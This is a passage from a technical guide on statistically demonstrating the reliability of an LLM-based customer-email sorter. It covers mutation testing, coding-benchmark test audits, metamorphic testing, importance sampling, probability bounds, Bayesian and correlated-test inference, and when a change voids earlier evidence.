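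1. Make at least 20 copies of the sorter, each with one seeded defect. For example, remove an instruction, swap the definitions of two queues, cut off every message after 50 words, or use a weaker model.
2. Run each copy and the original on 10,000 unlabelled messages from the log, and have people check the messages on which the two disagree. Keep only the copies that clearly misroute more than 1% of messages, because a sufficient suite may pass the others.
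3. Run the suite once on each remaining copy, exactly as in the real test.
4. Count the copies that fail at least one case.

A suite that catches 95% of defective copies of the component would miss four or more out of 20 less than 2% of the time, so four misses are enough to refute the claim that a suite is that good. If the suite catches 15 of the 20, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from 51% to 91%. Catching all 20 doesn't prove the claim, because the one-sided 95% lower limit is only 86%. The suite would have to catch 59 out of 59 to raise that limit to 95%. The defects also need to differ from one another, since ten ways of deleting the same rule provide little more evidence than one.

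The size of the defects matters as much as their number. Suppose the team measures these failure rates for four defective copies:

| Seeded defect | Failure rate | Chance that 20 random cases catch it | Chance that 299 random cases catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of two queues swapped | 30% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Weaker model | 5% | 64% | almost 100% |
| Long messages cut off | 2% | 33% | 99.8% |
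| Rule about dangerous products removed | 0.2% | 4% | 45% |

Almost any suite will catch the swapped queues, so a team that seeds only large defects will overestimate how well its suite detects defects. Removing the rule about dangerous products leaves the sorter within its overall 1% limit, but if all the misrouted messages are urgent, the sorter misses 10% of urgent messages, 100 times the acceptable rate. The team needs the separate suite of urgent messages to catch that defect reliably.

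### Published mutation tests

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay defines twelve kinds of mutation for AI agents. Four change the prompt, by replacing a word with a synonym, reordering the instructions, adding irrelevant text or dropping an instruction. Three change the tools, two the model and three the context. A mutation counts as killed only if the verdict changes, or if the pass rate or the pattern of outputs shifts by more than chance would explain. A single different answer isn't enough, because an agent's output can vary without any mutation.

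AgentAssay's published experiments include 750 runs for mutation analysis, on five models and three kinds of task, but Bhardwaj gives no mutation scores and says the experiments with deliberately added faults are still in preparation. In the headline result, AgentAssay detected changes in behaviour, such as output length, 86% of the time, while pass/fail testing detected none. That figure doesn't measure caught faults either. Every agent in the comparison kept a 100% pass rate, so pass/fail testing had no drop to find. A team that counted these behaviour changes as kills could credit its suite with catching a defect when no case had failed.

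Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, do report scores. They took ten workflows in which several agents use tools and may pass requests to one another, and tested 1,084 mutants. The best of three ordinary suites was a smoke test, a quick check of the parts of the workflow closest to where requests enter. It noticed 72% of the faults that changed which tools the agents used or how they passed on requests, and only 56% of the faults that led an agent to use a forbidden tool. Results for particular faults varied widely:

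| Fault | Noticed by the smoke test | Noticed by a random 10% of all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loses access to a tool | 100% | 71% |
| Tool returns errors or malformed data | 73% | 11% |
| Two agents' instructions swapped | 63% | 44% |
| Agent's instructions removed | 38% | 27% |
| Ban on using a tool removed | 28% | 19% |

Some of these percentages are based on few mutants. The smoke test detected 14 of the 37 mutants with removed instructions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 55%.

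The suites often missed a removed ban because ordinary tests cover what an agent should do, and the agent seldom tries the forbidden action unprompted. The sorter's prompt might contain a similar rule, such as "never send a report of fraud to billing, even if it mentions a charge". Deleting that rule would not change the suite's results if no test included a fraud report that mentions a charge.

These scores are probably higher than a typical team would get. Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only faults that their most thorough suite detected, which is why that suite scores 100%. They also counted a fault as detected if the agents' behaviour changed in at least two of three runs, even when the final answer was still acceptable. A suite that checked only final answers would probably have detected fewer faults.

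Seeded defects may also be unlike real ones. Bertolino and Strigini considered seeded defects realistic for small procedures, but warned that large, mature programs often fail for subtle reasons that are hard to imitate, and that two faults can hide each other. If the sorter's provider updated the model, the update might slightly change how the sorter handles hundreds of borderline messages, and deleting one instruction would not imitate that change.

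A language model can also design the defects. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and Wang, 2026) proposes showing a model the existing tests and asking it to write a faulty program that passes them. The sorter's team could ask for a prompt that handles all 20 test messages correctly but misroutes other mail, then add cases that it fails. Finding such a prompt wouldn't refute the claim for a random sample of 299 messages, because that claim covers only sorters whose builders hadn't seen the cases.

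### Drawing fresh cases

If the suite is sufficient, a sorter that passes it should also do well on new messages from the same mail. To check this, the team freezes the sorter, draws another 299 messages at random, has people label them without seeing the sorter's answers, and runs each message once. It takes at least seven failures to show that the sorter's failure rate is above 1%. If that many messages fail, the suite has passed a sorter that a sufficient suite would pass at most 5% of the time.

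The evidence is stronger if the team does this for several versions of the sorter. Suppose it wrote 15 drafts of the prompt and ten passed the original 20 cases. Fresh messages then show that six of those ten misroute more than 1% of the mail. A suite that caught 95% of bad drafts would let through about six in 120. The team wrote only 15 drafts, so the claim that the 20 cases were sufficient is no longer believable.

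### Programs that passed small test suites

Coding benchmarks provide the largest experiments of this kind, because researchers can write more tests for programs that have already passed. EvalPlus, an early example from 2023, expanded HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, to about 80 times as many tests and found failures that the original tests had missed. It generated new inputs with a language model and by altering existing inputs, and took the expected outputs from reference solutions.

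More recent audits have examined SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs described earlier. SWE-bench's tests come from the human developers who fixed each problem and wrote tests to check their own fix rather than to catch every wrong one. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports the results of running 877 fixes that had passed against all the tests the original developers had available, instead of only the benchmark's selection. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests for fixes by 30 leading agents in *SWE-ABS*. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews these audits and an experiment in which fixes first had to pass tests written by a program and were then run against tests that the researchers had held back.

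| Fixes that had passed the first tests | Number | Failed the further tests |
|---|---|---|
| Three systems, 2025 audit | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| 30 leading agents, 2026 audit | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, program-written first tests | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| GPT-4o, program-written first tests | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |

In the experiment with Claude and GPT-4o, letting the models revise their code after seeing the test results made a pass less informative. Each model produced 22 more fixes that passed those tests, but the number of fixes that passed them and failed the held-back tests also rose, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o.

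Yu and colleagues seeded defects by having a language model write wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, then added tests to reject them. In one task, the code had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 agents' fixes passed even though they would break on a password stored as a number. With the stronger tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Extra tests written to run the relevant lines of code exposed wrong fixes in 198 of the 500 tasks, and adding the tests based on seeded defects raised this to 251.

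A rejected program may still be correct, because new tests can contain mistakes. Yu and colleagues found that some of their new tests for 53 tasks required details of the reference solution that a correct fix didn't need, and they corrected or removed those tests. Excluding all 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected fixes. Human-written tests have the same problem. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of these flaws made the tests reject correct solutions. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned.

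OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, human reviewers most often blamed tests that were too weak. A review by AI agents, with a final check by a researcher, put the figure at 4.1%.

These percentages don't apply to the sorter. They give the share of programs with at least one detected fault, and the tests that found the faults often used unusual inputs. A fix that breaks on numeric passwords might work for nearly every user. But the need to check each new failure does apply. When the sorter fails on a new message, a second person should choose the queue independently before the team concludes that the sorter is wrong.

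### Changing messages in known ways

Labelling is the main cost of drawing fresh cases. *Metamorphic testing* avoids much of it by checking how two answers relate to each other, without needing to know which queue is right. The team takes real messages that aren't in the suite, changes each one, and runs both versions. The routing rules determine what should happen:

| Change to the message | Expected effect on the queue |
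|---|---|
| Replace the customer's name or order number with another | None |
| Add a greeting or a common typing error | None |
| Translate it from Portuguese into English | None |
| Replace "my parcel is late" with "you charged me twice" | Moves from deliveries to billing |

If a change should have no effect and the two versions go to different queues, at least one answer is wrong. This is true even if the difference comes from random sampling, because the customer would have received the wrong answer all the same. So if the sorter fails on a share $p_1$ of the original messages and $p_2$ of the changed ones, the share of pairs with different answers, $v$, satisfies

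$$v \le p_1 + p_2.$$

A value of $v$ above 2% therefore means that the average failure rate across the two sets is above 1%. With 300 random pairs, 11 mismatches are enough to show this with 95% confidence. Swapping one customer's name for another's produces messages as typical as the originals, so a result like this would refute the claim that a sorter that passes the suite meets the 1% limit. Translated messages may be easier or harder than real ones, so mismatches on them indicate a problem but don't show how common it is in real mail.

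The inequality works in only one direction, so zero mismatches don't show that the failure rate is low. A sorter that sent every message to billing would produce no mismatches on the first three changes in the table. The last change would expose that sorter, which is why the team needs some changes that should alter the answer. Translated pairs will reveal a sorter that handles English correctly but misroutes all Portuguese messages, even if nobody on the team reads Portuguese.

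Huo and colleagues recommend metamorphic testing as a starting point for agents, whose correct output is often hard to specify in advance. Bhardwaj lists relations that should hold in longer tasks. For example, reordering the documents an agent has retrieved shouldn't change the facts in its answer, and reordering its list of tools shouldn't change the result of a task with a clear solution. The team has to be sure that each relation it tests should hold. If its members disagree about whether a change should matter, the requirements are unclear, and the team can't conclude anything about the component from a mismatch.

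### Searching for failures

People who build a component tend to test the situations they had in mind while building it. Someone else, or a program that generates and alters messages, may find others:

1. Write down what is in scope, such as any message that a customer could plausibly send in a supported language.
2. Give the tester or program the routing rules and a fixed budget, such as 5,000 messages. A search program can start from real messages and keep altering those on which the sorter's answer varies between runs.
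3. Record every attempt, including the passes.
4. For each apparent failure, ask a second person whether the message is in scope and which queue is right.
5. Group the failures by cause, and use a random sample of the log to estimate how common each group is and how often the sorter fails on it.

Step 4 can remove many apparent failures. In the 2025 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a program searched for inputs on which an agent's fix behaved differently from the human developer's, and it flagged 260 of the 877 fixes. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

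Step 5 shows whether the search has refuted the team's claim. Suppose the tester finds that the sorter misroutes replies that quote an earlier email, because it reads the quoted text as the new complaint. If such replies make up 3% of the mail and the sorter misroutes all of them, its failure rate is at least 3%. A suite of 20 random messages would include none of these replies 54% of the time, so its perfect score could easily be luck. For a suite of 299, the chance of including none is about 1 in 9,000. If the larger suite had none, the team should suspect that its sample wasn't random.

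A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found a problem that existed. The team can check this by giving the tester a copy of the sorter with a deliberately added defect, without revealing that it has one. If the tester finds nothing wrong with that copy either, the clean result for the real sorter is weak evidence.

### What a found failure proves

One confirmed failure on an in-scope message refutes the claim that the sorter never fails, but not the claim that it fails less than 1% of the time. A sorter with a failure rate of 0.5% would meet that limit and still misroute about 3,650 messages a year, and a good search might find any of them.

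The number of failures found doesn't give the sorter's failure rate either. If 200 of the 5,000 messages in a search fail, the 4% reflects how the tester chose the messages. A more skilful tester might reach 40% with the same sorter. The team can estimate the failure rate from a search only if it knows how likely the search was to select each message, so that it can weight the results.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It chose those tasks because its model had trouble with them, so the percentage doesn't describe the whole benchmark, though a reader could easily assume it does. The audit establishes only that at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are seriously flawed.

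### Why easily detected faults can be a bad sign

Bertolino and Strigini showed that the team can be wrong to prefer a sorter whose faults are easy to detect, even though passing the suite would be stronger evidence that such a sorter has none. They were responding to researchers who had advised developers to write programs that are more likely to fail if they contain a fault.

Suppose there is a probability $\pi$ that a program has no faults, and that a faulty one fails on a share $h$ of inputs. If the tests represent real use and the grader is perfect, the expected failure rate after $n$ passes is

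$$h \cdot \frac{(1-\pi)(1-h)^n}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-h)^n}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the program is faulty despite passing. Raising $h$ lowers that probability, but it also means that any remaining faults cause more failures. For 20 passes and a 10% initial chance of having no faults, the results are:

| Failure rate if faulty, $h$ | Chance of no faults after 20 passes | Expected failure rate |
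|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 12% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 48% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 91% | 1.9% |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 0 |

A program with an $h$ of 10% is four times as likely to be free of faults as one with an $h$ of 1%, but its expected failure rate is almost six times as high. Making faults more visible reduces the expected failure rate only once $h$ is large enough for the tests to catch nearly every faulty program. A sorter built on a language model has almost no chance of being perfect, so a higher $h$ only means that it fails more often.

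A program that passes a severe test can still be more likely to be faulty than not, because 95% confidence isn't a 95% probability that the program is perfect. In another of Bertolino and Strigini's examples, the tests catch 95% of faulty programs, but only 200 out of 10,000 programs are perfect, so a program that passes has a 29% chance of being perfect.

Mutation scores are useful for comparing two suites on one sorter, but not for choosing between two sorters. Suppose one prompt states each routing rule once, and another repeats the rules in worked examples. Deleting a sentence does more damage to the first prompt, so the same suite will kill more of its mutants, even though the second prompt is more robust.

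Bertolino and Strigini recommend checking a program's internal state as well as its output, which makes faults easier to see without making failures more common. If the model's interface reports probabilities, the team could log each queue's probability and investigate any message on which the right queue only narrowly beat a wrong one. Such a message passes the test but reveals a weakness that doesn't show up in the pass rate.

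## Showing very low failure rates

The team needs 2,995 passes to support its strictest limit, 1 missed urgent message in 1,000. Suppose some of those messages reported gas leaks, and the company could accept only 1 miss in 100,000. By the same equation, the team would need 299,572 passes without a failure.

| Limit on the failure rate | Passes needed (95%) | Time to receive that many messages | Time to receive that many urgent messages |
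|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.5 days | 75 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 15 days | 2 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 150 days | 21 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4 years | 205 years |

At a minute per message, labelling 300,000 messages would take one person about three years. If the labeller chose the wrong queue for 1 message in 1,000, that would create about 300 false alarms, and someone would have to check each one. The urgent mail would take 21 years to arrive, and the team would almost certainly replace the model long before then.

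### What testing alone can show

Some industries require much lower rates than these. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

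Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone with no other evidence could conclude after a program has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. They assume that failures occur at a constant rate and that every rate was equally plausible at the start. The chance that the program lasts a further time $t$ is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half, so the program has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. The sorter's 51% chance of handling its next 20 messages correctly is the same result, applied to separate runs instead of continuous time. A tester can give a program an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure only after watching it run that long without failure, which takes about 114,000 years.

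Prior confidence can make up for limited testing only if it is already very strong. In one example, an observer sees a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't avoid the problem, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones take ever longer to find. In test data from a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures reached after 40 failures, and 70 times the average reached after 130. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

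*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates test times for a flight system allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that failure rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years. A test with no failures would have to last three times as long to show with 95% confidence that the system meets that limit.

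Butler and Finelli allow one exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If it received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing would shrink to 1.3 years. The sorter is closer to this case, since a model server can handle many requests at once, but the team doesn't have 300,000 urgent messages with known answers. They also warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

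Several methods can reduce the number of tests needed or support a stronger claim with the same number. Each replaces some of the testing with an assumption that the team has to justify.

### Importance sampling

A random sample spends nearly all its runs on messages that the component handles correctly. *Importance sampling* draws more of the inputs that are likely to fail, then weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. If $P(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in real use and $Q(x)$ is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate from $N$ runs is

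$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{fail}(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},$$

where $\text{fail}(x_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

Suppose the sorter misroutes every reply that quotes an email in Polish and nothing else, and these replies make up 1 in 10,000 messages. A random sample of 1,000 messages would have about a 10% chance of including any of them. If the team draws half of its 1,000 test messages from this group, about 500 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is $500 \times 0.0002 / 1{,}000$, which is the correct 1 in 10,000.

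The difficulty is finding out where the failures are. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use the *cross-entropy method*, which learns $Q$ from the failures it finds:

1. Start with a $Q$ that makes all inputs equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of inputs from $Q$, run the component on them and keep those that fail.
3. Calculate how often each feature of the input, such as a particular number, occurs among the failures. Weight each failure by $P/Q$.
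4. Move $Q$ a tenth of the way towards those frequencies.
5. After ten rounds, mix in a share of the original distribution $P$, then estimate the failure rate with the weighted formula.

The mixing in step 5 prevents any single failure from dominating the estimate. If 10% of the draws follow $P$, no weight can exceed 10.

"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or 1 failure in 100,000. Kim and colleagues tested three fairly small models on nine templates for school arithmetic problems. Each template had blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of the problem. Each model answered each version several times, and its most common answer counted as its result.

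The failures were highly concentrated. On a problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one case it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of another model's failures occurred when the number for cups of water in the recipe's ratio was 1, and the model sometimes converted cups into teaspoons for no reason.

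Importance sampling took advantage of this concentration. Its largest gain was with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, with a majority vote of 16 answers, where it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for an equally narrow interval. With a vote of four, the same model and template showed almost no gain. In all other combinations of model, template and vote size, importance sampling reduced the number of runs by a factor of about 1 to 17.

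Voting helps because it removes most of the random errors and leaves the systematic ones, which are easier to target. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well without a vote, and the sorter has none because it answers each message only once. The lowest nonzero failure rate they measured was 1.7 in 10,000, which is 17 times the five-nines level. They left nine model-template pairs out of the efficiency comparison because they had found no failures to learn from.

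### When the sampler misses a group of failures

The weighted formula is unbiased only if $Q$ gives some probability to every input that can fail. Mixing the original distribution into $Q$ guarantees this, but the sampler can still miss a group of failures in any one test.

Suppose the sorter also misroutes every message that consists only of an order number, and these make up 2 in 10,000 messages. The true failure rate is then 3 in 10,000. The sampler has found the Polish replies but not the order numbers, so it takes 90% of its draws from the Polish replies and 10% from ordinary mail. In a test of 10,000 messages, only about 1,000 come from ordinary mail, and there is an 82% chance that none of them consists of just an order number. In that case, the team would report a failure rate close to 1 in 10,000, a third of the true rate, with a 95% interval less than 2% as wide as the estimate.

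A sampler that finds no failures gives weaker evidence than a random sample of the same size. In the method of Kim and colleagues, $Q$ doesn't change after a round without failures, so the search has no guidance on where to look next. The usual interval for the weighted estimate also has zero width if every run passes. The team can still calculate a valid upper bound, because at least 10% of the draws follow real use, but it can't assume that the other 90% covered the inputs that cause failures. With 300,000 passes, the bound would be 1 in 10,000, ten times the bound from random sampling.

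Importance sampling is therefore a good way to measure failures that the team knows how to find, but it is poor evidence that a component has no failures. It also requires the ratio $P/Q$ for every test input, which Kim and colleagues could calculate because they generated the problems themselves. No formula gives the probability of a free-text message, so the team would have to either sample from its mail log, where it controls each message's chance of selection, or limit its claim to generated messages.

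### Bounds from the model's own probabilities

A team that can read the model's token probabilities can add them up instead of sampling replies, even when a reply is several tokens long.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, describe a program that does this for one prompt at a time. It treats the possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and it repeats three steps:

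1. Pick the most probable reply that is still unchecked or unfinished.
2. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add those branches to the tree.
3. If it is finished, use a fixed rule to decide whether it is acceptable.

The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The chance of a failure is at least the total probability of the unacceptable replies found so far, and at most that total plus the probability of the replies not yet explored. Suppose that for one message the model gives the right queue a probability of 99.90% and one wrong queue 0.07%, and the program hasn't explored the remaining 0.03%. The chance of misrouting this message is then between 0.07% and 0.10%. These limits are certain. Sampling would take at least 2,995 runs of the same message to get the upper limit down to 0.10%,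 and with only 95% confidence.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with publicly available weights (the numbers learned in training). For each of three tasks, they used 300 prompts designed to provoke leaked email addresses, insecure code or toxic text. They called a prompt risky if the chance of an unacceptable reply was more than 10%. On the toxic text task, their program identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that sampled replies and added up their probabilities.

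The limits were still far apart, even though replies were at most 32 tokens long. On toxic text, the average gap exceeded 20 percentage points for every model, so the method is far from establishing a bound of 1 in 100,000 on text of that length. The limits could be much tighter for a sorter that replies with one queue name, because it has far fewer possible outputs. That advantage is lost if the model reasons before answering, because the program can cover only the final answer that follows one particular chain of reasoning.

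*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* explores the same kind of tree but adds up the probabilities of only the harmful replies. Exploring more branches never lowers the total, so it is a valid lower limit whenever the search stops, even if the method for choosing branches is unreliable. The paper chooses branches using the model's internal activity, which differs between harmful and harmless replies. For one prompt, a search of about 1,000 tokens showed that the chance of a harmful reply was at least 6 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful replies and gave an upper limit of about 5%. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a lower limit can show that a model is unsafe but cannot show that it is safe.

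Both methods need the model's probabilities, and the second also needs its internal activity. A team that rents a model may not have access to either. BEAVER's bounds also apply only at temperature 1.

Even a team with full access would have to sample messages. Suppose it analyses 299 random messages and finds that none has more than a 0.1% chance of going to the wrong queue. It can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all messages exceed that 0.1% chance. If the sorter always failed on those messages, its overall failure rate could be as high as about 1.1%. Knowing the exact probabilities means the team doesn't have to run the same message repeatedly, but it doesn't reduce the number of different messages the team has to sample.

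### Using evidence from before the test

A team usually knows something about its component before testing it, perhaps from tests of an earlier version or a similar product. A Bayesian calculation can combine that evidence with new passes, as Miller, Morell and colleagues did for software in *Estimating the Probability of Failure When Testing Reveals No Failures* (1992).

The usual way to express the earlier evidence is a *beta distribution*, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. The expected failure rate is $a/(a+b)$, and after $n$ passes it becomes

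$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}.$$

The Beta($a$, $b$) prior is uniform when $a = b = 1$. A team that chooses $a = 1$ and $b = 10{,}000$ claims as much confidence as if it had started from the uniform prior and seen 9,999 passes. Its 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3.00 in 10,000 before any testing and 2.91 in 10,000 after 299 passes. The second limit comes almost entirely from the prior, so the team has to show that its earlier evidence is equivalent to 9,999 passes.

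Such evidence is hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product every time. After five successes out of five, if nothing else is known, the rule of succession gives the next product an 86% chance of succeeding. They think even this is optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

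### Conservative Bayesian inference

A beta distribution assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, and most people don't know enough to justify all of those probabilities. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only one or two beliefs about the failure rate. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable result.

Suppose the team's evidence justifies 75% confidence that the sorter's failure rate is at most 0.1%, and it has no opinion about the remaining 25%. The least favourable prior places the 75% at exactly 0.1%. It places the 25% just above the team's limit of 1%, where a bad sorter has the best chance of passing. If $\theta$ is the initial confidence, the probability after $n$ passes that the sorter meets the 1% limit is at least

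$$\frac{\theta \times 0.999^n}{\theta \times 0.999^n + (1-\theta) \times 0.99^n}.$$

For $\theta = 75\%$, this reaches 95% after 204 passes. With 90% initial confidence, 83 passes are enough. With 50%, the team needs 326, more than the 299 required by the ordinary test. The result is a probability about this particular sorter, but it is only as reliable as the evidence behind the initial figure.

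### Doubts about whether tests are independent

Like the ordinary bound, these calculations assume that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens if the assessor isn't sure of that. Its model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that one failure is followed by another. If that probability is higher than the failure rate, failures cluster, and so do passes.

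In the extreme case, the tests either all pass or all fail. A program that fails 1 time in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing the whole suite, however long it is, so passes after the first add no information. Salako and Zhao mention that something similar could happen in practice if the test cases are all unusually easy or the grader can't recognise failures.

A small doubt of this kind can eventually outweigh any number of passes. Suppose the team starts with these beliefs about its sorter:

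- There is a 70% chance that it misroutes 0.1% of messages.
- There is a 25% chance that it misroutes slightly more than 1% and the tests are independent.
- There is a 5% chance that it misroutes slightly more than 1% and all the tests share one result.

| Passes without a failure | Probability that the failure rate is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 400 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 41% |
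| 10,000 | less than 0.1% |

The first few hundred passes make the second possibility unlikely. After that, the perfect record starts to look suspicious. A sorter with a 0.1% failure rate should fail about three times in 3,000 runs and has only a 5% chance of no failures, whereas a test in which every case shares one result would produce a perfect record 99% of the time.

Three failures in 3,000 runs would leave the team more confident than none, because they would rule out the possibility that all the tests share one result. The team would expect three failures at a 0.1% failure rate and 30 at a 1% rate, so in this simple example it would be almost certain that the sorter meets its limit. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) considers a fuller set of possibilities and also finds that a few failures can leave more confidence than none.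 Its calculation is more cautious, because tests can be strongly correlated without all sharing one result. After a few failures, confidence eventually approaches certainty, but this may take a very large number of further passes.

The 2023 paper also shows how sensitive the result is to the assumption that tests are independent. After 100,000 passes, one of its examples gives a 99% upper bound of 4.7 in 100,000 if the tests are certainly independent. With a prior probability of just 0.35% that they are positively correlated, the bound rises to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher. Allowing for negative correlation, where a failure makes the next failure less likely, makes almost no difference when every test passes.

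These results are deliberately pessimistic, and the steep fall in the table depends on assuming that the component can't be perfect. If the team replaced its 0.1% failure rate with zero, its confidence would level off at 93%. A zero failure rate isn't realistic for a language model, so the team needs to address the doubt directly. Sending known bad results through the grader and drawing messages at random over several weeks would make both of Salako and Zhao's explanations much less likely, which would support a very strong claim more than another 100,000 passes would.

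### Adding a second check

A company that can't show that its sorter misses fewer than 1 urgent message in 100,000 could add a second check. For example, a person or another program could look through the ordinary queues for urgent messages. If the sorter misses 1 urgent message in 1,000 and the check overlooks 1 in 100, multiplying the two rates gives

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

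The team could apparently support this with 2,995 tests of the sorter and 299 of the check, instead of 299,572 tests of both together.

Multiplying the two failure rates is correct only if the check catches messages the sorter misses as often as it catches urgent messages in general. There is good reason to doubt this. Suppose 1% of urgent messages are worded so oddly that the sorter misses 10% of them and the check overlooks 90%. On all other urgent messages, the sorter never fails and the check overlooks 0.1%. Overall, the sorter still misses 1 in 1,000 urgent messages and the check about 1 in 100. But the chance that both fail is $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$, or about 1 in 1,100. That is 90 times the product of their overall rates, and the check catches only 10% of the sorter's misses.

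Neither the sorter nor the check influences the other in this example. They fail together because they find the same messages difficult, which Littlewood and Strigini give as a reason why even programs developed separately fail together. In general, if $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ are the chances that the sorter and the check fail on message $x$, then

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \bar{f}\,\bar{g} + \text{Cov}(f, g),$$

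where $\bar{f}$ and $\bar{g}$ are the overall failure rates and the covariance is positive when the same messages tend to be hard for both. Two language models that learned from similar text may well have this problem, and so may a person who approves the sorter's choices by reflex.

In the best-known experiment on this question, which Butler and Finelli describe, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, and versions failed on the same input far more often than if their failures had been independent.

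Testing can't easily show that rare failures are independent. Butler and Finelli give the example of two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times as often, a test lasting 100 years would probably still produce no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the failures were independent.

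The team could avoid the assumption by measuring the check only on urgent messages that the sorter has missed. To show that the check overlooks fewer than 1% of these, the team would need 299 of them, and the check would have to catch every one. A sorter that misses 1 urgent message in 1,000 would have to process about 299,000 urgent messages to produce that many misses, which is almost exactly the number needed to test the sorter and the check together. A weaker claim needs far fewer misses. If the check catches the first five, the team can say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 55% of the urgent messages the sorter misses.

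Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that don't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Plants that need a lower risk add separate safety mechanisms. For reports of gas leaks, the company could publish an emergency telephone number on the contact form and have a person read every message within an hour. A missed message would then cause only a short delay, so the company might be able to accept a failure rate high enough for the team to test.

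## Keeping the evidence valid after a change

Suppose version 14 of the sorter correctly routes 299 random messages, so the team can claim that it misroutes fewer than 1% of messages. A month later, someone adds a sentence to the prompt because customers have started asking about a new product. The company is now running version 15, which has not passed any tests.

The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts good behaviour in past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), who describe this rule in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think it may be too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. But a new sentence in a prompt can affect the answer to any message, so the rule is a sensible default for the sorter.

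### Changes that end a claim

| What changes | Example for the sorter | How the team can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider puts a new model behind the same name | Log the model identifier in each reply, and send a regular probe |
| Prompt or settings | Someone adds a routing rule | Compare file fingerprints |
| Tools and code | The order lookup returns dates in a new format | Compare file fingerprints and software versions |
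| Retrieval data | Someone edits the help pages that the program adds to the prompt | Keep a dated, fingerprinted copy |
| Serving software | The provider moves the model to different chips | Send a regular probe |
| Mix of messages | A new product brings new kinds of complaint | Track the weekly share of each language, channel and queue |

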